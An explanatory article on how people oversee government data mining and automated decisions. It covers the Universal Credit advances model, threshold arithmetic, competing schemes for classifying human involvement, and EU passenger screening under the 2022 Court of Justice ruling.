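# Human control over data mining and automated decisions in public institutions

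## Where can people act on a public decision system?

Public bodies use software to search their records, score people, and recommend or make decisions about benefits, taxes, policing and borders. The software, officials and procedures together form a decision system. *Big Data, Predictive Algorithms and the Virtues of Transparency (Part One)* (Danaher, 2014) describes how the US tax authority uses algorithms to pick out people who may have understated their income, after which human agents choose whom to audit. People shape such a system at many points, most of them long before an official looks at an individual case.

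In 1977, the US government's Project Match compared welfare records with federal employment records to find employees who were fraudulently collecting welfare. EPIC (2025), a US privacy organisation, counts it among the earliest government uses of data mining. A person decided what a suspicious record looked like, and the computer only looked for matches. EPIC observes that in newer systems the software both finds the pattern and interprets it, and agencies increasingly let it trigger decisions.

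### Data mining and its confusing vocabulary

Data mining means searching large datasets for useful patterns. *Data Mining as Search* (2013), by the law professor Tal Zarsky, uses a stricter definition from computer science, which requires the patterns to be "valid, novel, potentially useful and ultimately understandable". Some data mining is descriptive, as when investigators search financial records for frauds that have already happened. In predictive data mining, software derives rules from old cases and then applies them to new and often incomplete records. The accuracy of its predictions depends on whether the old patterns still hold.

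It matters for human control whether people or an algorithm supply the pattern used in a search, but writers use the terms for this distinction inconsistently. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, calls a search "subject-based" if people determine the pattern beforehand and "pattern-based" if the algorithm finds it, a distinction he credits to Zarsky's *Governmental Data Mining and its Alternatives*. Rubinstein, Lee and Schwartz, in *Data Mining and Internet Profiling*, use "pattern-based" for nearly the opposite, a search in which an investigator models how guilty people behave and then looks for matches in databases. They call a search "subject-based" if it gathers information about people whom the police already suspect. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, also start their subject-based analysis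 from known individuals, but their pattern-based analysis uses statistical inference, much like Zarsky's.

The two usages may have diverged because a search for a known suspect is one kind of search that people fix in advance. In a 2014 post on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher writes that predetermined patterns typically relate to "specific people or events", which helps explain how one meaning could shift to the other.

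The US Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act of 2007 required agencies to report "pattern-based" searches for signs of terrorism or crime, but exempted "subject-based" searches. It also exempted programs that solely detect fraud, waste or abuse in a government program, so it does not cover a system that only looks for benefit fraud. The *2024 Data Mining Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes analysts who narrow their data with "limiting parameters", drawn partly from assumptions about how terrorist groups have behaved. The office places this work outside the statutory definition, but it looks rather like a pattern-based search as Rubinstein and colleagues use the term. EPIC reviewed 29 agency reports and found that the intelligence office and the Department of Homeland Security applied the distinction between pattern-based and subject-based searches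 inconsistently.

A *pre-set pattern* is a search criterion that people write before the software searches the data. A *learned pattern* is a search criterion that the software derives from past data.

### Written rules, learned models and what people can understand

Automation does not require AI. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) covers both systems that run on predefined rules and systems that use machine learning. A predefined rule might flag every welfare claimant who also appears on the federal payroll. An official can read that rule, object to it and change it.

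Developers build a learned model from past cases with known outcomes instead of writing its rules by hand. A training procedure adjusts the model until its scores separate the cases that turned out to be fraudulent from the rest as well as possible. This still takes plenty of human work, which Lehr and Ohm (2017) divide into steps that include cleaning and partitioning the data, selecting a type of model, training, tuning and assessment. Zarsky likewise says that analysts choose the datasets and the level of error they will accept, although they do not choose the factors in the learned patterns. He warns that it is easy to overestimate how automatic the process is, because the analysts' part is often hidden.

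Danaher, again following Zarsky, calls a process interpretable if people can reduce it to an explanation in human language, and non-interpretable if it relies on factors too complex for that. The line is not sharp. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) treats interpretability as the degree to which humans can comprehend a model or decision, and *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes a spectrum of models. The latter prefers models with few variables partly because people can handle only about seven items, plus or minus two, at once. Interpretability also doesn't depend only on whether a person or a machine supplied the pattern. A learned model with five variables may be easy to understand, while a thousand interacting rules can be too complex for anyone in the institution to follow, even if competent officials wrote each one.

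### One case, from purpose to appeal

According to Danaher's summary, Zarsky splits prediction into collecting data, analysing it and using the result. Dividing the process into more steps makes it easier to see who decides what. One example is Britain's Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit whose claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from the Department for Work and Pensions, describes how the department screens these requests for fraud. The department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25.

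People set a system's purpose when they decide whether to have one and what it should look for. The department previously verified every claimant's circumstances at a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. It later chose to concentrate its checks on the requests with the highest predicted risk.

People can act on the data, since officials choose which records the software may use. The advances model uses live information from the claim, and the department trained it on the outcomes of earlier advances. Some of those outcomes presumably reflect what officials believed at the time, in which case the training data also contains their mistakes.

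People can act on the pattern or model, either by writing the criterion themselves or by training a model to derive one. The department trained a classifier that sorts requests into high risk and not high risk. Because the department withholds the architecture and the datasets, outsiders know that it made choices but cannot examine them.

The model estimates the probability that a claim is fraudulent, and someone has to choose the threshold for acting on that estimate. Staff review the claims that score above the threshold, as the legal magazine Counsel explains. Whoever chooses the threshold therefore also determines how many claims staff must review.

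*Flag or recommendation.* The system flags requests above the cut-off for someone to look at. Other systems go further and recommend a decision. Designers also choose what the official sees. The department does not show the employee the risk score or reveal that the model produced the referral, and it also sends the employee requests from a randomised control group. The European Data Protection Supervisor cautions that a recommendation already results from a series of automated steps, such as determining which data are relevant.

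*Review.* An employee examines the available information and approves or declines the request.

At the execution stage, the department pays or refuses. The harm a mistake does depends on rules that people made earlier. Approved requests that the model had flagged take a median of one day longer than those that went through automatically. A refused applicant may ask again, and the refusal does not automatically end the underlying benefit claim.

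*Appeal.* Claimants can appeal against a payment decision in the ordinary way, though the department offers no distinct process for the model.

Staff can also use a system's results to change the system itself. The Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model flagged some age groups more often than the comparison group, although its flags for those groups were correct less often. A reviewer checking referrals one at a time could hardly have spotted this pattern. The department decided to retrain the model.

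### What a threshold does to 100,000 claims

In this invented example, an agency pays 100,000 benefit claims, 2,000 of them wrongly. Its system flags 5,000 claims, and 1,000 of those are wrongly paid.

| | Wrongly paid | Correctly paid | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 94,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all claims that are wrongly paid, which is 2,000 out of 100,000, or 2%. A *false positive* is a flag on a claim that was correct, and there are 4,000 of them. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, 1,000 out of 5,000, or 20%. *Recall* is the share of wrongly paid claims that the system catches, 1,000 out of 2,000, or 50%.

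If a system flags 5,000 claims and is wrong about four out of five, it finds 1,000 wrongly paid ones. Picking 5,000 claims at random would find only about 100, so the system does ten times better than chance. Both the error rate and the comparison with chance are accurate, but an agency will tend to publish the comparison because it is more flattering. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, reports that its advances model is around three times as effective as random selection, but nobody can work out from that figure how many honest applicants the model flags.

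Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of correct claims that the system wrongly flags, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In the example, *f* is 4,000 out of 98,000, about 4.1%, and the formula gives 20%. If only 20 of the 100,000 claims are wrongly paid, and *r* and *f* stay the same, the system catches 10 of them and flags about 4,080 correct claims, so roughly one flag in 400 is right. Flags are right less often only because wrongly paid claims are rarer. Much of the scepticism about mining data to find terrorists is based on this arithmetic. In testimony to a US congressional committee, the Cato Institute, a research foundation, argued that terrorism is too infrequent for sound statistical modelling and that attempting it would expose law-abiding people to investigation.

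Benefit errors are far more common than terrorist plots. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) put the overpayment rate for Universal Credit at 9.7% in 2024–25, and staff in one large review programme found that 20% of the claims they checked were incorrect.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. If the invented agency raised its threshold, it might flag 1,000 claims and find 400 of them wrongly paid. Precision would double to 40%, but recall would fall to 20%, and the agency would miss 1,600 wrongly paid claims. No statistic can determine which result is better, because that depends on how the agency weighs needless investigations against lost money and how many reviewers it can afford.

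Filling in the table also requires knowing the truth about every claim, which no agency does. The Department for Work and Pensions counts a flag as correct when a human decision maker then refuses payment, so any mistakes its staff make affect its measured precision. Recall is harder to measure because it requires checking claims that the system did not flag. In the invented case, a random sample of 1,000 such claims would contain only about ten wrongly paid ones.

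Even a perfect reviewer would clear all 4,000 false positives and stop the 1,000 wrong payments among the flags, but would miss the other 1,000 wrong payments because they were not flagged. Only someone who can change the data, the pattern or the threshold, or who samples the unflagged claims, can catch those.

### From fixing the pattern to full automation

Danaher describes human involvement as a range. People can fix the pattern that the software searches for. They can let it find the pattern and then scrutinise what it recommends. They can carry out its recommendations as "mere implementers", with a formal power to decide that they do not really use. Or they can leave the whole decision to the machine. (For some of these degrees he borrows labels such as "human in the loop" from the debate about military drones.)

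The range combines two choices that an agency can make separately: who supplies the pattern, and what an official does with the result. It is therefore not a single scale of decreasing human control. An agency could use a rule written by people to stop payments automatically whenever two databases disagree, without anyone examining the individual case. The advances model uses a learned pattern, and an employee decides each flagged request. Interpretability complicates both choices. Danaher notes that officials who formally keep their place in a non-interpretable system may be poorly equipped to second-guess it.

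A single system can involve officials in some people's cases and not in others. The Department for Work and Pensions describes human intervention as the "ultimate safeguard" in its advances model and says that the model makes no automated decisions. This is true of the requests that the model flags, which a person decides. But when the department measures delays, it compares those requests with ones "that are approved automatically", so other applicants may get the money without any official having looked at their requests.

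## How are the forms of human control classified?

By the early 1980s, the officials who handled Dutch student grants could do little more than accept or reject the decisions a computer proposed. They were still formally responsible, but in practice they "merely pressed a button", according to Bovens and Zouridis (2002) in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. Whether such an official controls the decision depends on how control is defined. Scholars have classified human involvement by the person's place in the process, how much the machine does, whether a decision can happen without the person, whether the person's answer can change it, and who in the agency has room for judgement. Almost every one of these criteria puts the Dutch officials in a different category.

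### In, on and out of the loop

The best-known labels come from the debate about robotic weapons. A weapon has a human in the loop if it selects targets and uses force only when a human commands it. With a human on the loop, it does both on its own while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody watches it or can override it.

Danaher takes these definitions from the law professors Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale and applies them to tax enforcement. In the in-the-loop version, an algorithm picks people to audit only when an official asks it to. In the on-the-loop version, it constantly sorts through the data and issues recommendations, arrest warrants or court summonses on its own, and human agents choose whether to act on them. In the out-of-the-loop version, the machine does everything.

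The labels lose some of their meaning when applied to tax administration instead of weapons. An on-the-loop weapon fires unless somebody stops it. An arrest warrant has no effect until somebody carries it out, so Danaher's agents can prevent an arrest by doing nothing, which makes them rather like the soldier who has to give the command. His in-the-loop official starts the search, which is different from approving its result. The Dutch grants official was in the loop by the weapons definition, because no grant went out until he pressed the button, but on the loop by Danaher's tax example, because the computer made its proposals unprompted and he chose whether to follow them.

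In 2012, during the debate over weapons, the campaign organisation Human Rights Watch used the term "fully autonomous weapon" both for weapons without any human supervision and for on-the-loop weapons whose supervision was so limited that they were effectively out of the loop. The concern about limited supervision is sensible, but this usage mixes up a person's role with how effective they can be in it.

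### Ten levels of automation

An older scheme measures how much of the work the machine does. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how operators control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. In the form that later became standard, the scale runs as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
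2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then carries it out.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
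10. It decides and acts on its own and ignores the person.

The grants official worked at level 5. At levels 7 to 9, the person cannot stop a decision before it takes effect, and the levels differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. This difference matters to a public agency because an official who hears about every decision may eventually notice a problem.

However, a single number cannot show which parts of a task are automated. An agency can let software gather and analyse all its data and still leave every decision to an official. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The Universal Credit advances model, for instance, automates much of the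 analysis but leaves an employee to decide on flagged requests.

Parasuraman and his co-authors meant this as a tool for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They also warned that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. Sheridan later remarked that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

### Required approval and the power to intervene

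Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the person's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-point scale, although this looks like one small step among nine. At level 5, a decision takes effect only if the official approves it, whereas at level 6 it takes effect unless the official intervenes. Baum and Laux compare required approval to a gate and the power to intervene to a switch.

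If the only reviewer in an office falls ill for a week and 500 cases arrive, a system that needs approval leaves 500 people waiting, while one that only allows a veto sends out 500 decisions that nobody has examined.

Baum and Laux use this difference to redefine the two labels. A person is *in the loop* of a decision process if no run of the process can effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is *on the loop* if the process produces decisions by default without them, but they can step in to prevent, change or override a decision, or to change the process itself. "By default" means that nobody outside the process intervenes. "Effectively" covers cases like that of the grants official, where the computer had already worked out the grant but the result had no effect until he accepted it. A compulsory sign-off therefore puts a person in the loop, even if it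 has become routine.

Taken literally, the definitions of "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not cover a system that requires an official for only some cases, as the Universal Credit model does for the requests it flags. If all requests are treated as one process, the official is not in the loop, because that process can produce decisions without an official. The official is not on the loop either, because flagged requests do not go through by default.

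The remedy is to divide the process into separate decisions and classify each one. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver has a different role in each decision. Whether a system has a human in the loop therefore depends on which decision is meant, and an agency has some freedom to pick the one that makes its human control sound best.

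People on the loop can also act at different times. In the *synchronous* mode, they can intervene before a particular decision takes effect. They don't have to watch live, so an official's check of a batch of penalties the evening before the agency sends them counts as synchronous. In the *asynchronous* mode, they review past decisions, perhaps in a weekly audit, and correct how the system will behave in future. In the *anticipatory* mode, before the system runs, they set limits on what it may do. Baum and Laux count this as involvement, and not simply as design, only if the people who set the limits can look at how the system behaves and revise the limits.

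Only synchronous control, which takes place while a case is being decided, can protect the person concerned from a wrong decision. A later audit may protect other taxpayers from a faulty rule, but it does not by itself help someone the rule has already fined. Appeals are hard to classify because the official who hears one can reverse a particular decision, but only after it has taken effect.

### Can the person's answer change the result?

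A person may be necessary to a decision and still have almost no say in it. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) try to capture this with the *oracle machine*, an idea from computability theory, the study of which problems step-by-step procedures can solve. An oracle machine is an ordinary program that can also pause at certain points, pass a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. The model leaves out how the oracle arrives at the answer.

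In a decision system, the software is the program and the official is the oracle. The term "oracle" doesn't imply wisdom, since Chiodo and colleagues allow the official to be wrong, tired or inconsistent, and several people may take turns in the role. They assume only that the developer can't predict the official's answers and has to design the software around whatever they are.

A question put to an official is a *real query* if the set of possible results depends on the answer. "Have you read the file?" is not a real query if the software carries on identically after yes and no, or if the two answers lead through different screens to the same decision. The power to stop the process without any result does not make a question a real query either.

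This gives three kinds of arrangement. Let *x* be a case, *h*(*x*) the software's result for that case, and *f* the official's way of answering questions.

*Trivial monitoring* involves no real queries. The result is *h*(*x*), or nothing if the official stops the process. An *endpoint action* involves exactly one real query, at the end, and the official's answer is the result, *f*(*h*(*x*)). An *involved interaction* has several real queries, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and the software uses each answer to compute the next query.

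Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the three forms of control with a route planner. The planner can show the driver one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from. Alternatively, the driver can tell it that she wants to visit her sibling. It then asks when she has to arrive, what she needs to bring and who is coming, and may advise her to take the train.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where it is possible, because it gives people more chances to correct the machine and each question reveals something about what the software is doing at that point. However, it also makes it harder to establish which answer led to a bad result, and so who is responsible. Their theoretical argument shows that an official who answers more real queries can have more influence, but not whether officials use that influence well. They also expect that long exchanges may tire people and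 let small biases accumulate.

The number of questions is also not enough to classify a form of control. A fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions gives the official mathematically the same choice as a single list of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options, but only the series is practical for a person to use.

It can be difficult to tell from the outside which arrangement an agency has. Suppose a program must guess the sum of two unknown whole numbers, and it asks whether the first is even, then whether the second is. The first answer alone rules out no possible sum, so the first question is not a real query. The second is, because the two answers together determine whether the sum is even. Without the first question, the second would rule out nothing either and would no longer be a real query. Whether an official's answer matters therefore depends on the whole computation, and someone who watched only the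 official could not know whether it did. The software might ignore the answers or even reverse them.

This scheme conflicts with the one that separates gates from switches. If the grants official could only let the computer's decision through or block it, Baum and Laux would put him in the loop, since no grant went out without him. Chiodo and colleagues would call his work trivial monitoring, which they classify as a form of being *on* the loop.

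The conflict partly depends on the effect of a refusal. If an official blocks a penalty, the person is unaffected, and one can fairly say that the process produced no result. If an official refuses to pay a benefit, the claimant goes without money, and the refusal is a decision like any other. The same yes-or-no screen therefore counts as trivial monitoring for the penalty and as an endpoint action for the benefit.

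### Who in the agency has discretion?

Bovens and Zouridis classify whole agencies rather than single decisions. They start from the *street-level bureaucrat*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion in how to apply the rules. Officials of this kind once handled Dutch student grants. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned them to ask how they were doing. They also gave a young woman less than a young man because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department rejected a student he had seen arriving by car.

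In a *screen-level* bureaucracy, officials handle cases through a computer that structures most of the work. In a *system-level* bureaucracy, software handles the routine cases, and the remaining staff design and maintain systems, manage the operation, or deal with questions and objections. Bovens and Zouridis describe human involvement in individual cases as "full" at street level, "partial" at screen level, and "none" at system level.

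The label "partial" covers a wide range of human roles. After a new law in 1986, Dutch staff typed students' forms into a computer, which made and printed the decision. A person assessed an application only if the student objected. The earlier official with the button could reject a decision and the typist could not, though both belong to the screen-level period. The typist is also hard to classify under Baum and Laux's definition. There would have been no decision without the typing, so a literal reading puts the typist in the loop, unless the decision process is taken to start only after the data are entered.

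In their bureaucracy scheme, Bovens and Zouridis also argue that when officials lose discretion, it moves to the people who design the system, because they have to settle what vague legal terms mean before the software can apply them. The designers of the student finance system, for example, turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm in a way that an administrative court later rejected. A designer's reading of the law applies to everyone, whereas the official who disapproved of cars could harm only the students whose applications reached him.

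Even the category "none" needs some care, because people can still decide many cases in system-level agencies, although software selects which ones. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) found in *Automated Discretion* that computers decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns received each year in the Netherlands. Pre-set fraud-risk rules selected the rest, roughly 1.1 million a year, for officials to handle. In Dutch child benefit, the computer made 77% of the decisions in 2014. Zouridis and colleagues also note that in complicated areas of law, officials can steer the outcome by how they enter information.

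The scheme is meant for agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed rules. In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis left open whether policing, teaching or nursing would develop in the same way.

### Four systems in five schemes

The disagreements are easier to see with the same systems side by side. These four are invented but typical.

In passenger screening, a border agency writes down criteria, such as a one-way ticket bought with cash, and software compares them with passenger lists. An officer examines each match and decides whether to let the passenger through, ask questions or carry out a search.

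A learned model assigns fraud scores to benefit claims. If a score exceeds a threshold, the software proposes refusing the claim. An official must either approve the refusal or order payment, and the software carries out that decision.

*Penalty.* Software finds late tax returns and issues a fixed penalty after 48 hours unless an official cancels it.

In tax assessment, software calculates each person's tax from employers' data and sends the bill. Staff can look up a bill but are not notified when it is sent. Every three months, auditors check a sample and can have the rules changed.

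For passenger screening and the fraud score, the table covers only the cases that the software flags, and no human is in the loop for the rest.

| What the scheme sorts by | Passenger screening | Fraud score | Penalty | Tax assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the loop (weapons debate) | In | In | On | Out |
| Level of automation, 1 to 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Four functions | Software collects and analyses; officer chooses and acts | Software does everything except make the final choice | Software does all four, subject to veto | Software does all four |
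| Required approval or power to intervene | In the loop | In the loop | On the loop, synchronous | On the loop, asynchronous |
| Real queries | One: endpoint action | One: endpoint action | None: trivial monitoring | No questions to a person |
| Type of bureaucracy | Screen-level | Screen-level | Screen-level or system-level | System-level |

The definitions conflict most clearly over the tax assessment. Under the weapons labels, no human is in or on the loop because nobody can stop a bill, but Baum and Laux's definitions put the auditors on the loop because they can change how the system behaves in future. An agency could therefore use one respectable definition to say that people oversee its tax assessments, and a critic could use another to call them fully automatic.

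For the penalty, the type of bureaucracy depends on what the officials do. If they open most cases within the 48 hours, human involvement is partial. If they hardly ever look, there is effectively none. The classification under the other schemes is the same in both cases, because it depends on what the officials are able to do. If the agency also let officials reduce the penalty, they would have a real choice between results, which is more than trivial monitoring, but the system would still be at level 6 and the officials would still be on the loop.

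The agency with the fraud score might respond to a backlog by letting a proposed refusal take effect after 48 hours if nobody has dealt with it. This would move the system up one level on the ten-level scale, but by Baum and Laux's definitions the official would go from necessary to dispensable. Their distinction is clearly the better guide to this change, since claimants would start to lose money without anyone having looked at their claims.

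None of the schemes shows that the border agency wrote its own criteria while the fraud model derived its pattern from past cases. The two systems get nearly the same labels throughout the table. The anticipatory mode comes closest to capturing the difference, since the people who write and revise the border criteria are on the loop in that sense. But so are the people who set and adjust the threshold for the fraud score, even if they don't know why the model gives a claim a high score.

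### The same label, with and without effective control

Even where the schemes agree, they describe a person's position without showing whether the person achieves anything in it. Every label in the table could stay the same whether the penalty system proposed 20 penalties a day or 2,000. An official with an eight-hour day would have 24 minutes for each penalty in the first case and about 14 seconds in the second.

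A case at the Melbourne Cricket Ground in April 2025 resembles the passenger screening. Chiodo and colleagues recount that an automated security scanner flagged two men as they entered. Staff were supposed to check them by hand but never passed a metal-detecting wand over them, and the men got into the stadium with firearms. This was nominally an endpoint action, in which people were supposed to make the final decision.

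An arrangement can also change from one type to another without anyone redesigning it. Chiodo and colleagues describe this happening with the credit scores of the German company SCHUFA, where a person formally made the final choice but a court treated the arrangement as an automated decision.

Baum and Laux try to distinguish an official's position in the decision process from their effectiveness. They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is prepared for the task and able to monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. An official who approves everything without thinking is in the loop but does not meet this definition. An attentive official who can only veto decisions may protect people better, even though decisions take effect by default.

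Baum and Laux also point out that two people in the same position can think in different ways. One judge may weigh a risk score against her own reading of the case, while a clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for years may have come to see danger the way the system does, even when overriding it. Their test is whether the person could have reached the same judgement independently. A fraud officer who has spent five years looking only at claims that a model selected might well fail this test, and would be a weaker check on the model than a newcomer with the same job title and the same power to override it.

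## What do people control when they fix the search pattern in advance?

European governments screen air passengers with criteria that officials write before the software runs. The data come from the passenger name record (PNR), an airline's file on a booking, which can include the itinerary, contact details, form of payment, travel agent, seat and baggage. The EU's PNR Directive of 2016 requires every member state except Denmark to set up a Passenger Information Unit that receives these records and searches them for signs of terrorism and serious crime.

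### From the booking to the border

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of the directive's first two years, reports that airlines send the records 24 to 48 hours before a flight's scheduled departure. They include only the data they collect for their own business, and nobody has verified what the passengers entered. In some countries, travel agencies and tour operators make up to half of all reservations, and they often give the airline little more than a name. Staff cannot use a payment criterion, however well written, to flag someone whose payment details never reach the unit.

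The unit's staff write the criteria beforehand, using past and current investigations and intelligence. Some countries require them to document how they designed each criterion and to test it on old passenger data, so that they can drop criteria that produce matches outside the directive's purpose. In many units the data protection officer, who monitors whether the unit handles data lawfully, also helps develop and review the criteria.

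Software then checks every passenger on the flights concerned against the criteria. It also checks the records against databases, such as lists of wanted people. The criteria are meant to find people the authorities do not already know about, which a database search cannot do.

Staff examine each flag by hand and either confirm or discard it. They send confirmed flags to the police, customs or another competent authority, which decides whether to question, search or arrest the passenger. Under the directive, that authority may not rely on the automated result alone to make a decision that significantly affects someone.

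### Cash tickets and roundabout routes

Most of the criteria in the European Commission's review describe how people book and travel. One matches passengers who paid cash for a last-minute ticket on a route that drug traffickers often use. Others match bookings through travel agencies that traffickers are known to use, routes that are longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose, or luggage that does not fit the destination and length of stay.

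After the arrest of several drug smugglers, one unit wrote criteria that later matched a passenger who was unknown to the police and carrying 4 kg of heroin. In another case, a match suggested that someone might be travelling to a terrorist training camp. Analysts found that this person had made the journey many times while trying to hide the final destination, and the authorities later confirmed a link to a violent extremist organisation. National authorities chose these cases to illustrate the system's value, so the cases show that criteria can work, but not how often they do.

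Even a short criterion involves several decisions. Someone who turns the cash-ticket example into a rule has to settle whether "the last moment" means 24 hours or 72, which routes count, and whether a passenger must meet all three conditions or only two. If the rule requires all three, it will flag fewer innocent people but miss a courier who pays by card. A colleague who disagrees can point to the exact condition and propose another.

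However, the idea for a criterion need not come from a person. The directive allows units to analyse passenger records to create and update their criteria, and the European Commission says this may reveal a route that drug traffickers are particularly likely to use. The Commission also expects the software to distinguish "normal" behaviour from risky behaviour using benchmarks drawn from the whole passenger population. An official may therefore write down a rule that first came from a computer, though people certainly control the decision to adopt it.

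### Most flags did not survive review

In 2019, the automated search flagged 0.59% of the passengers whose data the units had collected, and the units passed on 0.11% after manual review. The shares for 2018 were 0.25% and 0.04%. The number of flags that reviewers discarded follows from these percentages:

| Per 100,000 passengers | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged by software | 250 | 590 |
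| Discarded by reviewers | 210 | 480 |
| Passed on to other authorities | 40 | 110 |
| Share of flags discarded | 84% | 81% |

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) relied on the same review in 2022 when it said that "at least five out of six" matches (83%) were incorrect in the two years. The published percentages support this for 2018, but the 2019 figure is slightly too low, even allowing for rounding.

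The European Commission concluded from the figures that the screening was well targeted, because it left the vast majority of travellers alone. The CJEU pointed to the "fairly substantial" number of false positives. Both were right, because the Commission counted errors per passenger and the court counted them per flag.

These figures are now dated, since they come from the system's first two years, when some countries had hardly begun to use criteria and the units received data from only some of the airlines. The European Commission warned that the national statistics were not standardised enough for hard quantitative analysis. Two EU regulations from 2025 could also change the error rate. They deal with advance passenger information, the identity details in travel documents, which officials have long wanted as a check on unverified booking data.

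The numbers also combine matches against databases with matches against criteria. Some discarded flags must have come from mistaking a passenger for a wanted person with the same name, and these cannot be used to judge the criteria. A confirmed flag also does not mean that the passenger was guilty. The authorities that receive the flags often do not tell the unit what came of them, and the figures leave out offenders whom the software never flagged.

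The reviewers rejected about four flags in five, so they were not just approving what the software produced, as the Dutch grants officials had come to do. It is unknown whether they rejected the right ones.

### What the Court of Justice requires

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, decided in July 2017 to challenge Belgium's PNR law. As *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* recounts, Belgian law allows associations to bring such a case without an affected passenger. Belgium's Constitutional Court then asked the CJEU ten questions. In June 2022, the CJEU upheld the PNR directive, but only by reading it much more narrowly than many governments had.

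Under the judgment, the units may screen passengers only for terrorism and for serious crime that has at least an indirect link with air travel. They may check passengers only against databases of people or objects that are sought or under alert. The CJEU feared that a looser reading would let agencies use passenger records as a starting point for data mining and build detailed profiles of people merely because they intended to fly.

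The directive covers flights into and out of the EU, and governments may extend it to flights within the EU. After the judgment, a government can include all internal flights only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable, and only for a limited time. Otherwise it must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports and keep the selection under review. *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement* (Kuşkonmaz, 2026) reports that most member states found this technically and organisationally challenging, and that some asked for new legislation. Before the software applies any criteria, the choice of flights determines whose records it searches.

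The directive calls the criteria "pre-determined". The CJEU held that this word rules out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. The court also reasoned that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewer has nothing to check and the passenger cannot effectively challenge the result in court.

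The judges also set standards for the content of the criteria:

- They must target people whom one might reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime, for example because of how they prepare for and make a journey.
- They must take account of exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones. A criterion for last-minute tickets might, for instance, exclude passengers whose airline rebooked them after a cancellation.
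- They may not put people of a particular ethnic origin, religion or other protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, even if the wording is neutral.
- Units must review them regularly, and use what they have learned to reduce the number of false positives.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on EU data protection law, interprets the first of these standards even more strictly. According to its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025), the facts on which authorities target travellers must be capable of supporting a reasonable suspicion before the software runs. Reviewers apply the same standard when they decide whether to pass a flag on. If the criteria of 2018 and 2019 had met this standard, reviewers should not have needed to discard so many flags, although an unknown share of the discarded flags came from mistaken database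 matches.

Because the automated search makes so many mistakes, the CJEU held that the suitability of the whole system "essentially depends" on the manual check that follows. Units therefore need clear and objective criteria for the review too, so that staff treat similar passengers alike. The reviewer must consider whether the passenger may really be involved in a relevant crime and whether the search result is discriminatory. The unit must document the review, and it may not pass on a flag that gives no grounds for reasonable suspicion. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authority that receives the case must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

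So officials have to fix two sets of criteria in advance, one for the software and one for the people who check its flags. The second set limits the reviewers' discretion, which is part of its purpose. A reviewer who could confirm or discard flags on instinct might bring back the prejudice that the software's rules are meant to keep out.

Governments have been slow to put this into practice. Almost three years after the judgment, the EDPB still saw "a substantial lack of implementation efforts" across the member states. Kuşkonmaz lists six further requests for rulings on the directive as pending, five from German courts and one from Slovenia, but all of them date from 2020, and the 2022 judgment may already have answered many of the questions in them.

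### May a machine propose the pattern?

Suppose an analyst trains a model on the records of convicted smugglers, approves the result and then keeps it fixed. Lawyers disagree about whether a unit may use such a model. An article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the exact scope of the prohibition "debatable".

The wording of the judgment supports the analyst. The CJEU excluded systems that can alter their own criteria without human intervention or review, but a frozen model does not change until somebody retrains it. The model is also pre-determined in the ordinary sense, because the unit chooses it before screening anyone.

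The judgment's reasoning favours her opponents. The judges were worried about flags that nobody can explain, and a model with thousands of weights is no easier to explain once it has stopped learning. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* describes the judgment as an attempt to limit the use of self-learning algorithms in *developing* criteria, which would include the stage before the model is frozen. Some commentators go further and regard it as effectively a ban on machine learning.

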